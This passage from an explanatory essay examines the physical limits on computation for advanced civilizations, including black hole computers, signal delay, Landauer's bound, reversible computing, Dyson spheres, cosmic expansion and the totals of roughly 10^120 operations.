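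Ordinary matter's storage capacity grows only in proportion to its mass, since two kilograms have twice as many nuclei as one. A black hole's capacity grows faster than its mass, and above about 260,000 tonnes it can store more than the same mass of matter holding one bit per nucleus. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, a black hole that lasted a century would have a mass of about 335,000 tonnes, roughly that of the Empire State Building, and would be less than a thousandth as wide as a proton.

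A civilization that could compute with black holes would therefore have a reason to collect as much matter as possible and keep it in one place. It would be expanding in the amount of matter it controlled, but its computers would occupy an extremely small volume. Smart may be right that black holes would attract advanced civilizations, but the attraction depends on gathering a great deal of matter first.

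Not all of a black hole's energy would be available for computing. Reilly and Lloyd calculate its free energy by subtracting the thermal part, which is the temperature $T$ times the entropy $S$:

$$F = Mc^2 - TS = Mc^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}Mc^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}Mc^2$$

Exactly half is available for computation, and the other half drives the random fluctuations of the Hawking radiation. Losing half is trivial compared with the hundred or so doublings above.

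Getting an answer out is much harder. In principle, someone could program a black hole by choosing the matter that forms it, and read the result from the radiation it gives off. This works only if the radiation carries information about what fell in, which many physicists now believe but nobody has observed. Even then, Reilly and Lloyd explain that the radiation is completely random for the first half of the black hole's lifetime. After that, reading the result would require suitable measurements of all the radiation emitted so far, which could require complete knowledge of the black hole's internal workings.

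Reilly and Lloyd also cite arguments by Harlow and Hayden and by Aaronson that black holes scramble information much as a cipher does. Unscrambling it might take more computation than the black hole saved. Errors are another obstacle, because the number of operations a black hole performs far exceeds the number of errors it can store. Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how anyone could program a black hole and decode its answer. Until someone solves these problems, the figures for black holes are limits on what matter could do, not evidence that civilizations will compute with black holes.

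### How large a single mind can be

Even a computer with unlimited speed and memory must move information between its parts. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay on planet-sized computers, focuses on the time a signal takes to cross a system divided by the time one of its parts takes to complete a processing cycle. In the human brain, signals between regions take from a few milliseconds to about 100, and neurons fire at most about 100 times per second, so the ratio is between 0.1 and 10. In a microprocessor, it is about 0.3.

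The brain's fastest signals take roughly one millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a mind that ran at human speed and signalled with light could be 300 kilometres across. If it thought a million times faster and kept the same proportion between signalling and thinking time, it would have to fit within about 30 centimetres, or 30 metres if the brain's slowest signals were the standard.

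A mind that thinks ten times more slowly can be ten times as wide, with a thousand times the volume. If its parts are packed just as densely and each runs at a tenth of the speed, the whole performs a hundred times as many operations per second. So a civilization with plenty of matter that wants to build the most powerful unified mind it can has a reason to make that mind slow.

Gravity also limits this growth. Sandberg estimates that a solid ball of diamond would collapse under its own weight if its radius exceeded about 9,760 kilometres, roughly one and a half times the Earth's. Light takes 0.065 seconds to cross such a ball, so a mind that filled it could complete about 15 cycles per second if each cycle required a signal from the far side. A looser structure could be larger, but signals would take longer to cross it.

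The faster a mind thinks, the longer it seems to wait for a signal. The next table gives how long light's one-way journey would seem to take. The nearest star is about 4.25 light years away, and an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Journey | At human speed | A million times faster | A billion times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 centimetres | 1 nanosecond | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
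| The Earth's diameter | 0.04 seconds | 12 hours | 16 months |
| One astronomical unit | 8.3 minutes | 16 years | 16,000 years |
| To the nearest star | 4.25 years | 4.25 million years | 4.25 billion years |

### Whether delay argues against expansion

The online essay *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* argues that much faster minds would drift apart culturally, even on one planet. When messages took months to cross a continent, local groups invented words and customs faster than these could spread, so languages and cultures split. The telephone and the internet have cut the delay so much that cultures now converge. For minds a million times faster, communication would again be as slow relative to thought as it was before the telegraph. The essay also argues that faster minds would find colonization less and less worthwhile compared with improving their hardware, so complexity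 would grow "inwards, not outwards".

The argument has two parts, one about unity and one about impatience, and the part about unity is stronger. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, a magazine article, observes that a mind can't "be of one mind" if much of it doesn't yet know what is happening elsewhere. Each half of a mind divided between two stars would do an enormous amount of thinking before hearing from the other, so in practice they would be two separate minds exchanging messages.

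But a civilization can consist of many minds. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes a hierarchy in which small, fast units are synchronized internally and communicate with one another on slower timescales. The outside world might seem frozen to the individual members but move at a convenient pace for the civilization as a whole. Human societies already work this way, since countries make decisions more slowly than their individual citizens do.

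Communication can also be useful without conversation. Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, expects an exchange between inhabited planetary systems to take decades to centuries. He imagines that someone invented the internet 3,000 years ago and left recordings of Sophocles' plays. People might prefer this archive to a slow exchange of text with its makers. By his figures, a link carrying a billion bits per second could transmit the data in a human brain in about 90 days. Settlers could therefore send discoveries, art and even copies of themselves between stars without forming a single mind.

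Impatience is a weaker argument, because it applies to every physical project. The *subjective relativity* essay calculates that for minds a billion times faster than ours, developing new computer hardware would take about a million subjective years, even if nanotechnology reduced the job to eight hours. Speeding up a mind makes the wait for a starship and the wait for a new processor feel longer by the same factor, so it gives no reason to prefer the processor.

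Readers of the essay also questioned whether fast minds would be impatient. One thought that an agent's concern for the future should depend on its expected lifetime and how far ahead it can plan, not on how many thoughts it has in a day. Suppose a mind a million times faster than a human valued everything 1% less for each subjective year of delay. It would experience about 2,700 subjective years in a day, so a benefit arriving tomorrow would be worth about a trillionth of the same benefit today. Such a mind would have little reason to maintain its own power supply. Minds that survive for long are likely to measure delay in ordinary years, whatever their speed, and they could also pause or slow down while a probe was travelling.

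Other readers raised a version of the exclusivity objection, arguing that one exception, a mind willing to wait, would be enough. The divergence the essay predicts makes such an exception more likely, because it would produce a huge number of separate cultures.

Signal delay would also divide a compact civilization if its minds ran fast enough. Minds a billion times faster than ours would wait 16 subjective months for a signal to cross the Earth, longer than a letter took to travel between Spain and Peru in the sixteenth century. Signals across the solar system would take tens of thousands of subjective years. By Ćirković's reasoning about signal delay, his City-State would be far too large for minds this fast.

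A civilization could spread and still remain united by slowing its thinking. At a thousandth of human speed, a signal from the nearest star would seem to take a day and a half to arrive, and a society spread over several stars could converse roughly as people do by letter. But it would be vulnerable, because a faster rival could plan for centuries of its own subjective time while the slow society was still discussing the first report.

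## The energy cost of each operation and the end of efficiency gains

Heat will probably stop computers from improving long before they reach the limits on speed and memory. The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of heat that any machine must release for each irreversible operation. Once a civilization's machines reach that minimum, refining them further can't get more of these operations from the same energy. How far its machines are from the minimum therefore affects how long growing inwards, by improving them, can compete with gathering more energy.

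### The Landauer bound

In 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat. According to Reilly and Lloyd, Rolf Landauer later showed that only irreversible operations must do so. Landauer's bound on this heat follows from counting the states of a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1.

1. The entropy of something with $W$ equally likely states is $k \ln W$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. The cell has two states, so its entropy is $k \ln 2$.
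2. Erasing the cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before. It then has one possible state and an entropy of zero.
3. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least $k \ln 2$.
4. Surroundings at temperature $T$ gain entropy $Q/T$ when they absorb heat $Q$. Therefore

$$Q \ge kT \ln 2$$

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this minimum is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. At 2.725 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, it is $2.6 \times 10^{-23}$ joules, 110 times less. Gurses calls this minimum the thermal floor.

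The derivation assumes that nothing else in the machine records what the cell held. A controller that measures the bit first can set it without giving off heat, but it must then erase its record of the measurement. In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues came close to the bound by moving a microscopic bead into one of two wells. The heat released fell towards $kT \ln 2$ as they moved the bead more slowly.

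A gate in a high-performance chip uses about $6.5 \times 10^{-16}$ joules each time it switches, according to the 2023 industry roadmap that Gurses relies on. That is about 230,000 times the floor at 300 kelvin. Including the energy lost in power stations and cables raises the factor to about 520,000, or 5.7 orders of magnitude. Reilly and Lloyd's figure for a single small transistor is lower, about $10^{-16}$ joules. Reliability explains only part of the gap, since an energy barrier high enough to prevent thermal errors for the age of the universe is about 100 times the floor.

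### How reversible computing avoids the bound

An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. Someone who sees a 0 can't tell which of three input pairs produced it, so the gate has lost information. A Toffoli gate avoids this. It takes in three bits and puts out three, flipping the third bit if the first two are both 1 and changing nothing otherwise. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits. Since no two inputs give the same output, the number of possible states never falls, and the argument for the bound doesn't imply a minimum heat for the step.

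A long calculation leaves behind many intermediate results, and Landauer thought they would fill the memory (Earley 2020, *Engines of Parsimony*). Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can avoid this by running the program, copying the answer into blank memory, and then running the program backwards. The reverse run returns every helper bit to its initial state. A helper bit left in a changed state would still hold information about the calculation, so the machine couldn't use it again as a blank (*The Classification of Reversible Bit Operations*, 2015).

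In principle, a reversible computer could run without power. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described one made of perfectly elastic billiard balls on a frictionless table. But Bennett calculated that even if the balls started with perfect accuracy, the changing gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomize their motion within a few hundred collisions. A practical machine needs a continual supply of energy to keep the computation moving forward, and it releases that energy as heat.

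In the best known designs, the heat per operation is proportional to speed, so a device running at half speed gives off half as much heat for each step. Suppose $N$ devices each perform $f$ operations per second and give off heat $af$ per operation, where $a$ is a constant. The total power is $P = Naf^2$, and the total rate is

$$Nf = \sqrt{\frac{NP}{a}}$$

A civilization could therefore perform 1,000 times as many operations with the same power, but it would need a million times as many devices, each running at a thousandth of the speed. This arrangement suits problems that can be split into many parts, but not a mind that wants to think quickly.

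Earley applies the same reasoning to a spherical computer. The number of devices grows with the sphere's volume, but the heat has to leave through its surface. Making the sphere 100 times as wide can make it compute 100,000 times as fast if it is reversible, but only 10,000 times as fast if it is irreversible, because an irreversible computer's speed grows with its surface area. Earley argues that no realizable reversible machine can scale better than this. Gravity removes the advantage over irreversible machines at enormous sizes.

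### Why noise brings a cost back

Real computers make errors, and correcting an error is irreversible. A bit that flipped by accident has to end up the same as one that never flipped, so the correction merges two possibilities, as erasure does. Reilly and Lloyd describe how a reversible or quantum computer handles this. It takes in fresh blank bits, uses them to record which errors have occurred, and then erases them or stores them for good. If each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, a computation of $t$ steps uses up about

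$$t \, \varepsilon \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

blank bits. However small the error rate, the number grows in proportion to the length of the computation.

*Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, by Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, proves that a machine can't avoid this by preparing everything in advance. In their model, all the bits are present at the start, and each flips with probability $p$ at every time step. Reversible gates preserve the information in the machine, while noise multiplies it by at most $(1-2p)^2$ per step. With a 1% error rate, a million bits hold less than one bit of information after about 340 steps. A machine with $10^{24}$ bits lasts about four times as long. The limit no longer applies if fresh bits can enter during the computation.

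Some kinds of noise are less harmful than others. According to *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs* (2026), noise that makes quantum bits lose energy allows very long computations without an outside supply of fresh bits, because idle bits settle into their lowest-energy state and become blank again. Their entropy must still pass into cold surroundings.

The cost of correction can be very small. The table assumes that correction erases no more than the second law requires.

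| Chance of error per operation | Bits to erase per operation | Operations per erased bit |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.011 | 88 |
| One in a million | $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 47,000 |
| One in a trillion | $4.1 \times 10^{-11}$ | 24 billion |

Nobody knows how low error rates can go. Thermal errors become exponentially rarer as the barrier between a device's states gets higher, and the machine doesn't have to dissipate the barrier's energy. By Gurses's figures, a barrier of $30kT$ preserves a state for about a second and one of $71kT$ for about 14 billion years. But barriers don't prevent every error caused by cosmic rays or manufacturing faults.

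Slowing the devices down also eventually stops reducing the heat per operation. If errors occur at a constant rate per second, more of them occur during a slower operation. The heat per operation is then $af + b/f$, where $f$ is the number of operations each device performs per second and $b$ is the heat it gives off per second because of error correction. This is smallest at $f = \sqrt{b/a}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{ab}$. A given technology in a given environment therefore has a minimum heat per operation, even though logic alone doesn't require one.

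Present machines are far from these ideals. The best superconducting circuits that switch gently in this way give off about $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-20}$ joules per element, but they work at 4.2 kelvin. By Gurses's accounting, which includes refrigeration, they use about 30 to 30,000 times the floor at 300 kelvin. Quantum computers use reversible gates but reset many of their bits in every cycle of error correction. A projected machine with 20 million quantum bits would use about $10^{16}$ times the floor for each reset.

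### A scale for operations

Gurses's preprint, from September 2026, combines power and efficiency in one measure. If a civilization commands power $P$ and each irreversible operation uses energy $\varepsilon$ (here an energy, no longer an error rate), the number it can perform per second is

$$\Omega = \frac{P}{\varepsilon}$$

He then adds an efficiency index $B$ to the Kardashev index $K$:

$$B = \frac{1}{10} \log_{10} \frac{kT_0 \ln 2}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \Xi = K + B$$

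$T_0$ is 2.725 kelvin, the temperature of the sky, because the sky is the coldest place into which any civilization can radiate heat. $B$ is zero for an operation that uses the minimum energy possible at that temperature, and negative for less efficient operations. Multiplying the power by ten raises $\Xi$ by 0.1, as does cutting the energy per operation to a tenth.

Humanity's $K$ is 0.73 and the $B$ of its logic gates is $-0.78$, so $\Xi$ is $-0.05$. This would correspond to $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ operations per second if all the world's energy went into switching gates. The real number is much lower because data centres use about 0.7% of that energy. Gurses makes separate calculations for storing information, sending it and building things, because a civilization can't substitute one of these for another.

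The scale does not measure what the operations achieve. A random pattern and a working machine count equally if they contain the same number of specified bits, so a high $\Xi$ is not evidence of richer organization. The results also depend on what counts as one operation and on which gate represents current technology, and published switching energies differ by a factor of about 100. These uncertainties matter little for comparisons that span ten or twenty orders of magnitude.

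### How much of the past gain came from efficiency

Efficiency gains account for 92% of the rise in $\Xi$ for processing information since 1856, starting from the arithmometer, a mechanical calculator. They account for 82% of the rise for storage since 793, starting from a scribe, and 90% for sending messages since 1795, starting from the optical telegraph. These figures seem to strongly support Smart's claim that civilizations grow by using fewer resources for each function.

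For processing, though, nearly all of the efficiency gain is recent. Gurses estimates 12 joules per operation for an abacus, 3.8 for the arithmometer, 2.2 for a key-driven calculator of 1913 and 3.2 for ENIAC, the electronic computer of the 1940s. Between the years 1 and 1946, $\Xi$ rose by 0.23, and about 70% of that came from greater use of energy. From 1946 to 2025 it rose by 1.58, and only about 5% came from greater use of energy. The early figures are rough, since the one for the abacus relies on the speed of a champion in 1946. Even so, efficiency has been the main source of growth in computing for only about eighty years.

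Miniaturization explains less than half of the reduction in switching energy. The energy of one switching event fell by 11.7 orders of magnitude between a vacuum tube of about 1950 and a modern gate. A transistor gate uses energy in proportion to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of its voltage. Shrinking features from 10 micrometres to about 20 nanometres reduced the capacitance by a factor of about 500, and lowering the voltage from 5–15 volts to 0.7 volts reduced the energy by a further factor of 50 to 460. Together these account for 4.4 to 5.4 orders of magnitude, which Gurses considers an upper estimate. The other 6.3 to 7.3 orders came from replacing tubes with early transistors, which were smaller but also worked on different physical principles.

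### Why smaller devices don't lower the floor

The Landauer bound depends on temperature and the number of states, but not on size. A light switch, a molecule and the spin of an atomic nucleus each have an entropy of $k \ln 2$ if they are equally likely to be in either of two states, so resetting any of them takes the same minimum energy at a given temperature. Gurses finds that this minimum is the same at every level of the Barrow scale where he can identify an operation. This undermines Vidal's expectation that technology keeps becoming more efficient as it works at smaller scales, because smaller devices have brought energy use closer to the minimum without lowering it.

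Making devices very small can even increase the energy they use, because confining a particle to a smaller space takes more energy in quantum mechanics. For an electron switch at 300 kelvin, this energy exceeds the thermal floor once the switch is narrower than about 1.5 nanometres. At 2.725 kelvin, the limit is 15 nanometres, so the most efficient cold switches would be larger than the most efficient warm ones. Adding a single proton or neutron to a nucleus involves about $10^{11}$ times the thermal floor at 2.725 kelvin. Gurses points out that a machine may be able to recover such energy, so these figures are not strict minimums. But they give no reason to expect even smaller devices to save energy.

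The lower levels could give a compact civilization more power and storage, but they would not reduce the energy each operation uses. Fusing hydrogen releases about 40 million times as much energy per kilogram as burning it in oxygen, and storing a bit in each proton or neutron would make a very dense memory.

### How much growth is left

The table starts from humanity's present position and gives the remaining gains in irreversible operations per second.

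| Change | Gain in orders of magnitude | Where the resources are |
|---|---|---|
| Bring gates to the floor at 300 K | 5.7 | At home |
| Give off heat near 2.7 K instead of 300 K | At most 2.0 | Probably more matter than the planets contain |
| Raise power from $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ to $10^{26}$ W | 12.7 | One star |
| Raise power from $10^{26}$ to $10^{36}$ W | 10.0 | About 2.6 billion stars like the Sun |

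Power could therefore grow by 12.7 orders of magnitude to reach $10^{26}$ watts, or by 22.7 to reach $10^{36}$. The first 12.7 would not require interstellar travel, because $10^{26}$ watts is about a quarter of the Sun's output. Those 12.7 orders of magnitude, combined with better gates, would multiply the number of operations by more than $10^{18}$.

Efficiency gains are likely to end before growth in energy use does. At the device level, the gap of 5.4 orders of magnitude is about 18 doublings. Gurses cites an estimate that computing efficiency has doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000, which would close the gap in less than 50 years. The industry roadmap projects much slower progress, with the energy per switching event falling only by half between 2023 and 2033. At that pace, closing the gap would take about 180 years. If energy use grew by 1.7% a year, as it did in 2025, it would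 reach $10^{26}$ watts in about 1,700 years.

This changes the earlier comparison between efficiency and interstellar travel, in which efficiency doubled 65 times while a probe travelled to another star and built a swarm there. The efficiency of irreversible logic can double only about 18 more times at room temperature, or 25 with the coldest possible radiators. A civilization whose machines were already near the minimum energy per operation when it launched the probe would gain almost nothing from waiting.

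Once each operation uses the minimum possible energy for its temperature, a civilization can perform more operations only with more power, a colder place to put heat, or some new sink for entropy. It could expand its energy supply within its own star system for a long time. After capturing its star's light, it might burn other fuel there, but otherwise it would have to go to other stars.

Counting in orders of magnitude makes staying at one star look better than it would to an agent that values each operation equally. More efficient gates and a galaxy's power together offer roughly 28 orders of magnitude more computing, and more than 18 of those are available at one star. But the last ten multiply the total by ten billion, so nearly all the possible operations require other stars. An agent that wants only enough computing for a good life could reasonably ignore those operations.

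### Why cold computers need enormous radiators

Moving from 300 to 3 kelvin would allow 100 times as many operations per joule. A refrigerator can't provide this gain, because the heat it removes from a cold computer comes out at a higher temperature, and that temperature sets the minimum energy. The whole civilization has to give off its heat at a low temperature, and cold surfaces radiate very little. A sphere of radius $R$ loses

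$$P = 4\pi R^2 \sigma (T^4 - T_0^4)$$

where $\sigma$ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Gurses gives these radii:

| Power | Radius at 300 K | Radius at 3 K |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ W | $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ m (0.9 times the Earth's distance from the Sun) | $2.3 \times 10^{15}$ m (a quarter of a light year) |
| $10^{36}$ W | $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ m (1.4 light years) | $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ m (about 24,000 light years) |

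A hundredfold gain in operations requires a radiator with about 300 million times the area. A radiator at exactly the temperature of the sky would need an infinite radius. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) likewise finds that larger, colder spheres compute more, but with strongly diminishing returns.

The material is a bigger problem than the distance. Wright (2023) estimates in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of the Earth. A radiator of that thickness for $10^{26}$ watts at 3 kelvin would take the mass of about 240 million Earths, or more than 700 Suns. Even at a thousandth of a millimetre thick, it would take about 24,000 Earth masses, more than 50 times the mass of all the planets combined. A civilization that wanted to compute at 3 kelvin would therefore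 have a reason to collect matter from far away, unless it used much less power or waited for the sky to cool.

Wright finds that a civilization with limited material should usually do the opposite and build small, hot spheres. In his analysis, a complete sphere at temperature $T$ around a star of luminosity $L$ and surface temperature $T_*$ can perform

$$\frac{4}{3} \, \frac{L}{kT \ln 2} \left(1 - \frac{T}{T_*}\right)$$

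operations per second. The factor of 4/3 arises because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the same heat passing between two objects at temperature $T$. With a fixed mass per square metre, operations per kilogram are greatest when $T$ is three quarters of $T_*$. For the Sun, that is about 4,300 kelvin, too hot for any computer made of familiar materials, so practical spheres would have to be larger and cooler.

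Wright also finds little or no benefit in nesting shells so that each one runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it, a design Robert Bradbury called a Matrioshka brain. The number of operations depends on how much entropy leaves the outermost shell, and a single shell of that size can release as much.

A black hole could provide a colder heat sink. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ kelvin, which would lower the floor to about one 44-millionth of its value at the sky's present temperature. Gurses uses much larger black holes for the top of his scale, at $\Xi = 7.58$, a limit he says no system reaches. The colder sink is a better argument for Smart's destination than the trend towards density, because its advantage comes from the second law. But a surface near $6 \times 10^{-8}$ kelvin radiates less than $10^{-36}$ watts per square metre,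 and nobody knows how to deliver a civilization's entropy to a black hole with so little energy.

### If most computing becomes reversible

Reversible logic would remove the efficiency limit assumed in the comparison above. Gates could dissipate well below $kT \ln 2$ per step, so efficiency could double more than 18 times. $\Omega$ would then measure only how often a civilization could write results into used memory, clear errors and set disordered matter to a known state, rather than how much thinking it could do. The forecast that efficiency gains will end within about two centuries would also fail, unless noise or slow engineering happened to stop them at about the same time.

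The Landauer bound would still apply to every bit the civilization erased, and smaller devices wouldn't lower it. Placing atoms from a gas would also still require a minimum amount of energy. Copying a design into matter already in a known state has no such minimum, so the effect on construction would depend on the starting materials.

Reversible computing also makes matter more useful. If a civilization's computers are irreversible and already use the minimum energy per operation, extra processors don't help without extra power to run them. With reversible computers, it could run four times as many devices at half the speed and double its total computing on the same power, as long as slowing the devices down still reduces the heat from each operation. It could start by turning its own planets into computers, which would delay its need for other stars. But a second planetary system with as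 much matter and power as the first would double its computing, just as it would with irreversible computers.

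## How much an expanding civilization could gather and compute in total

If a second planetary system doubles a civilization's computing, a third increases it by only half, and the millionth by about a millionth. To keep growing by the same percentage, the civilization has to settle more new systems every year than it did the year before. Geometry and the speed of light soon prevent this.

### Cubic and exponential growth

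A frontier that moves outwards in all directions at speed $v$ encloses, after $t$ years, a volume

$$V = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi v^3 t^3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

The volume's percentage growth rate does not depend on the frontier's speed. After $t$ years of expansion the rate is $3/t$, which is about 3% a year after a century, 1% after 300 years and 0.03% after 10,000 years. In the Milky Way the rate drops to $2/t$ once the frontier reaches the upper and lower faces of the galaxy's thin disc, because the frontier can then advance only sideways.

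The world's energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025. Suppose a civilization has captured all the light of its own star and wants to keep growing at that rate by capturing others. Ivliev counts roughly 10,000 planetary systems within 100 light years. At that density, even if the civilization expands at the speed of light and captures equally bright stars on arrival, demand overtakes supply after about 950 years, when it needs 8.6 million stars. At a tenth of light speed, this happens after about 370 years. Sending light-speed probes 1,700 years in advance would postpone the shortage by less than 200 years.

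Kardashev's timetable would require humanity to expand faster than light. At his growth rate of 1% a year, humanity reaches Type III in about 5,800 years, but light from the Sun needs more than 70,000 years to reach the far side of the Milky Way.

Expansion can make a civilization far larger, but it can't sustain modern rates of economic growth for more than about a thousand years. This undermines the argument that humanity must spread to other stars because growth has to continue and the Earth is finite, but not the argument that a larger total is better, however slowly it accumulates.

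### The reachable universe

Over billions of years, the expansion of space also limits how far a civilization can spread. An ant on a rubber band that stretches at a steady speed eventually reaches the far end, even if the end moves away faster than the ant can walk. But if the band stretches by the same percentage every second, an ant that starts too far away never arrives. Cosmic expansion is approaching this accelerating pattern, so people can see some galaxies that they can never visit.

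Ord (2021) uses the term "affectable universe" in *The Edges of Our Universe* for the region that people could still influence. Big Think puts its edge 18 billion light years away at today's distances, but standard values for the expansion rate and the density of matter give about 16.5 billion. The region contains about 20 billion galaxies, roughly 5% of those now observable.

Real probes travel more slowly than light and reach less of it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate how much matter lies within reach at different launch speeds:

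| Region | Radius (billion light years) | Stars (kg) | All matter (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supercluster of galaxies | 0.3 | $2.7 \times 10^{45}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{47}$ |
| Reachable at 50% of light speed | 4.0 | $5.2 \times 10^{48}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{50}$ |
| Reachable at 80% | 7.6 | $3.5 \times 10^{49}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{51}$ |
| Reachable at 99% | 13.3 | $1.9 \times 10^{50}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{52}$ |

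Raising the expansion speed from 50% to 99% of the speed of light multiplies the matter a civilization can reach by 36. Learning to use every kind of matter instead of stars alone would multiply the usable matter by about 120, because stars make up less than 1% of the total. Dark matter, whose nature nobody knows, accounts for about 85%, and thin gas between the galaxies accounts for most of the rest.

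A civilization that delays its departure permanently loses some of this matter, but very slowly. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year, or about four of the 20 billion galaxies in reach. A million-year delay would lose 0.02% of the total. If the extra time allowed the civilization to launch at 99% of light speed instead of 80%, it would reach more than five times as much matter. Cosmic expansion is therefore a poor reason to hurry, although the risk that a rival might arrive first could be a better one.

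A civilization could settle distant galaxies and later lose contact with them. Gravity holds the galaxies within a group or cluster together, but the expansion of the universe carries separate groups and clusters apart. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the Local Group, which contains the Milky Way, will be completely cut off from its neighbouring supercluster in about 100 billion years. Colonies elsewhere could survive, but nobody at home would ever hear from them again, so a civilization that values shared knowledge gains little by settling beyond its own cluster.

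A civilization could instead bring distant matter home before cosmic expansion puts it out of reach. Colonies spread over billions of light years would turn part of their matter into energy and use it to push the rest back. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that, if the colonists travel outward at light speed, this could collect about 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster, though it would use up more than 92% of the matter within reach. If dark matter and thin gas can't power the journey, the yield falls by a factor of about 100.

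### Dyson's endless thought

In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could think for ever with a limited store of energy. He considered an open universe, which expands without end while its temperature falls towards absolute zero.

A simple example shows why this might work. By the Landauer bound, the minimum energy of an irreversible operation is proportional to temperature. Suppose a civilization performs a trillion of these operations, waits until its surroundings are half as warm, performs another trillion, and so on. If the first batch takes energy $E$, all the batches together take

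$$E\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \cdots\right) = 2E$$

The number of operations is unlimited even though the energy is finite. Because cold objects radiate slowly, Dyson proposed that life hibernate between active periods while its waste heat escaped.

The plan needs a temperature that keeps falling. In the late 1990s, observations of distant exploding stars showed that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that doesn't thin out as space grows. It creates a cosmological horizon at a fixed distance, and quantum theory predicts that this horizon gives off extremely faint radiation at a temperature of

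$$T = \frac{\hbar H}{2\pi k}$$

where $H$ is the rate of expansion. Gurses calculates a final temperature of $2.2 \times 10^{-30}$ kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues give $2.67 \times 10^{-30}$, because they use today's expansion rate and not the slightly lower one that the universe is approaching.

Vakili (2026), in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, calculates the minimum heat released by erasing a bit when the surroundings are at the horizon's temperature. This minimum falls in proportion to $1/t$ forever in a universe that contains only ordinary matter, as Dyson needed, but stays constant in one with only a cosmological constant. In the example above, the temperature can halve about 100 times from its present value. After that, the energy needed per operation stops falling, so a finite store of energy eventually runs out.

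This use of thermodynamics is not entirely settled. Trivedi (2024) found in *Landauer's principle and information at the cosmological horizon* that when the horizon loses one bit, its energy changes by only half the Landauer minimum, and suggested that the theory may be missing something. Vakili replies that the two energies are different quantities. A factor of two would make no practical difference to totals with more than a hundred digits.

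In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman call the future "particularly discouraging" if a cosmological constant dominates. They see hope only in computing that gives off almost no heat, which would allow infinitely many computations with finite energy under certain assumptions about how fast heat can escape. But they argue that a conscious being has to make observations and, if its memory is finite, erase what it no longer needs, and that both give off heat.

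*The Beginning and the End* describes Dyson's answer that the core of his argument survives if life is analog, storing information in continuously varying quantities. The book also cites his admission that his scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

Reversible computing wouldn't fully restore Dyson's hope either. A computer with a finite memory has a finite number of states, so if it ran forever without errors or new input, it would eventually return to an earlier state and repeat everything it had done since. From then on it would have no new thoughts, which matters to anyone whose objective is complexity.

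### Three totals near $10^{120}$

Once endless computing looked impossible, physicists could ask how much was possible. Three well-known answers are close to one another but count different things.

In 2002, Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, treated all the matter within the observable universe as one computer and asked how much it could have done since the Big Bang. If the universe has density $\rho$ and age $t$, the matter within a distance $ct$ has an energy of roughly $\rho c^5 t^3$. Dividing by $\hbar$ gives its greatest speed under the Margolus-Levitin bound, and multiplying by $t$ gives the total:

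$$\text{operations} \approx \frac{\rho c^5 t^4}{\hbar} \approx \left(\frac{t}{t_P}\right)^2$$

The last step takes the density of the universe to be close to $1/Gt^2$. The Planck time $t_P$ is $5.4 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds. Lloyd estimates about $10^{120}$ operations on $10^{90}$ bits, or on $10^{120}$ bits if gravity can also store information. He drops factors such as $2\pi$, and putting 13.8 billion years into the last expression gives $6 \times 10^{121}$, so the exponent is accurate only to within one or two.

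Lloyd's total covers every change of state, reversible or not, including ordinary particle collisions. It is both an upper limit on past computing and a lower limit on the operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's history. He generously estimated that all the computers people had ever built had performed no more than about $2 \times 10^{31}$ operations.

*Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) considers a civilization that sends out self-copying machines at almost the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it back to one central computer. Only matter within half the distance to the horizon, which is an eighth of the volume, can send radiation back in time. The expansion of the universe also stretches the radiation on its way, removing seven eighths of its energy on average. The civilization therefore receives a sixty-fourth of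 the energy within the horizon, or about $3.5 \times 10^{67}$ joules after a correction for the universe's present content. Dividing this by the Landauer minimum at the horizon's temperature gives a limit of $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ bits for the rest of time.

The machines could instead compute where they are and send only their results. That would avoid losing energy on the way, but each machine would have to finish before it lost contact with home. Krauss and Starkman find that this arrangement would process about a sixth as many bits.

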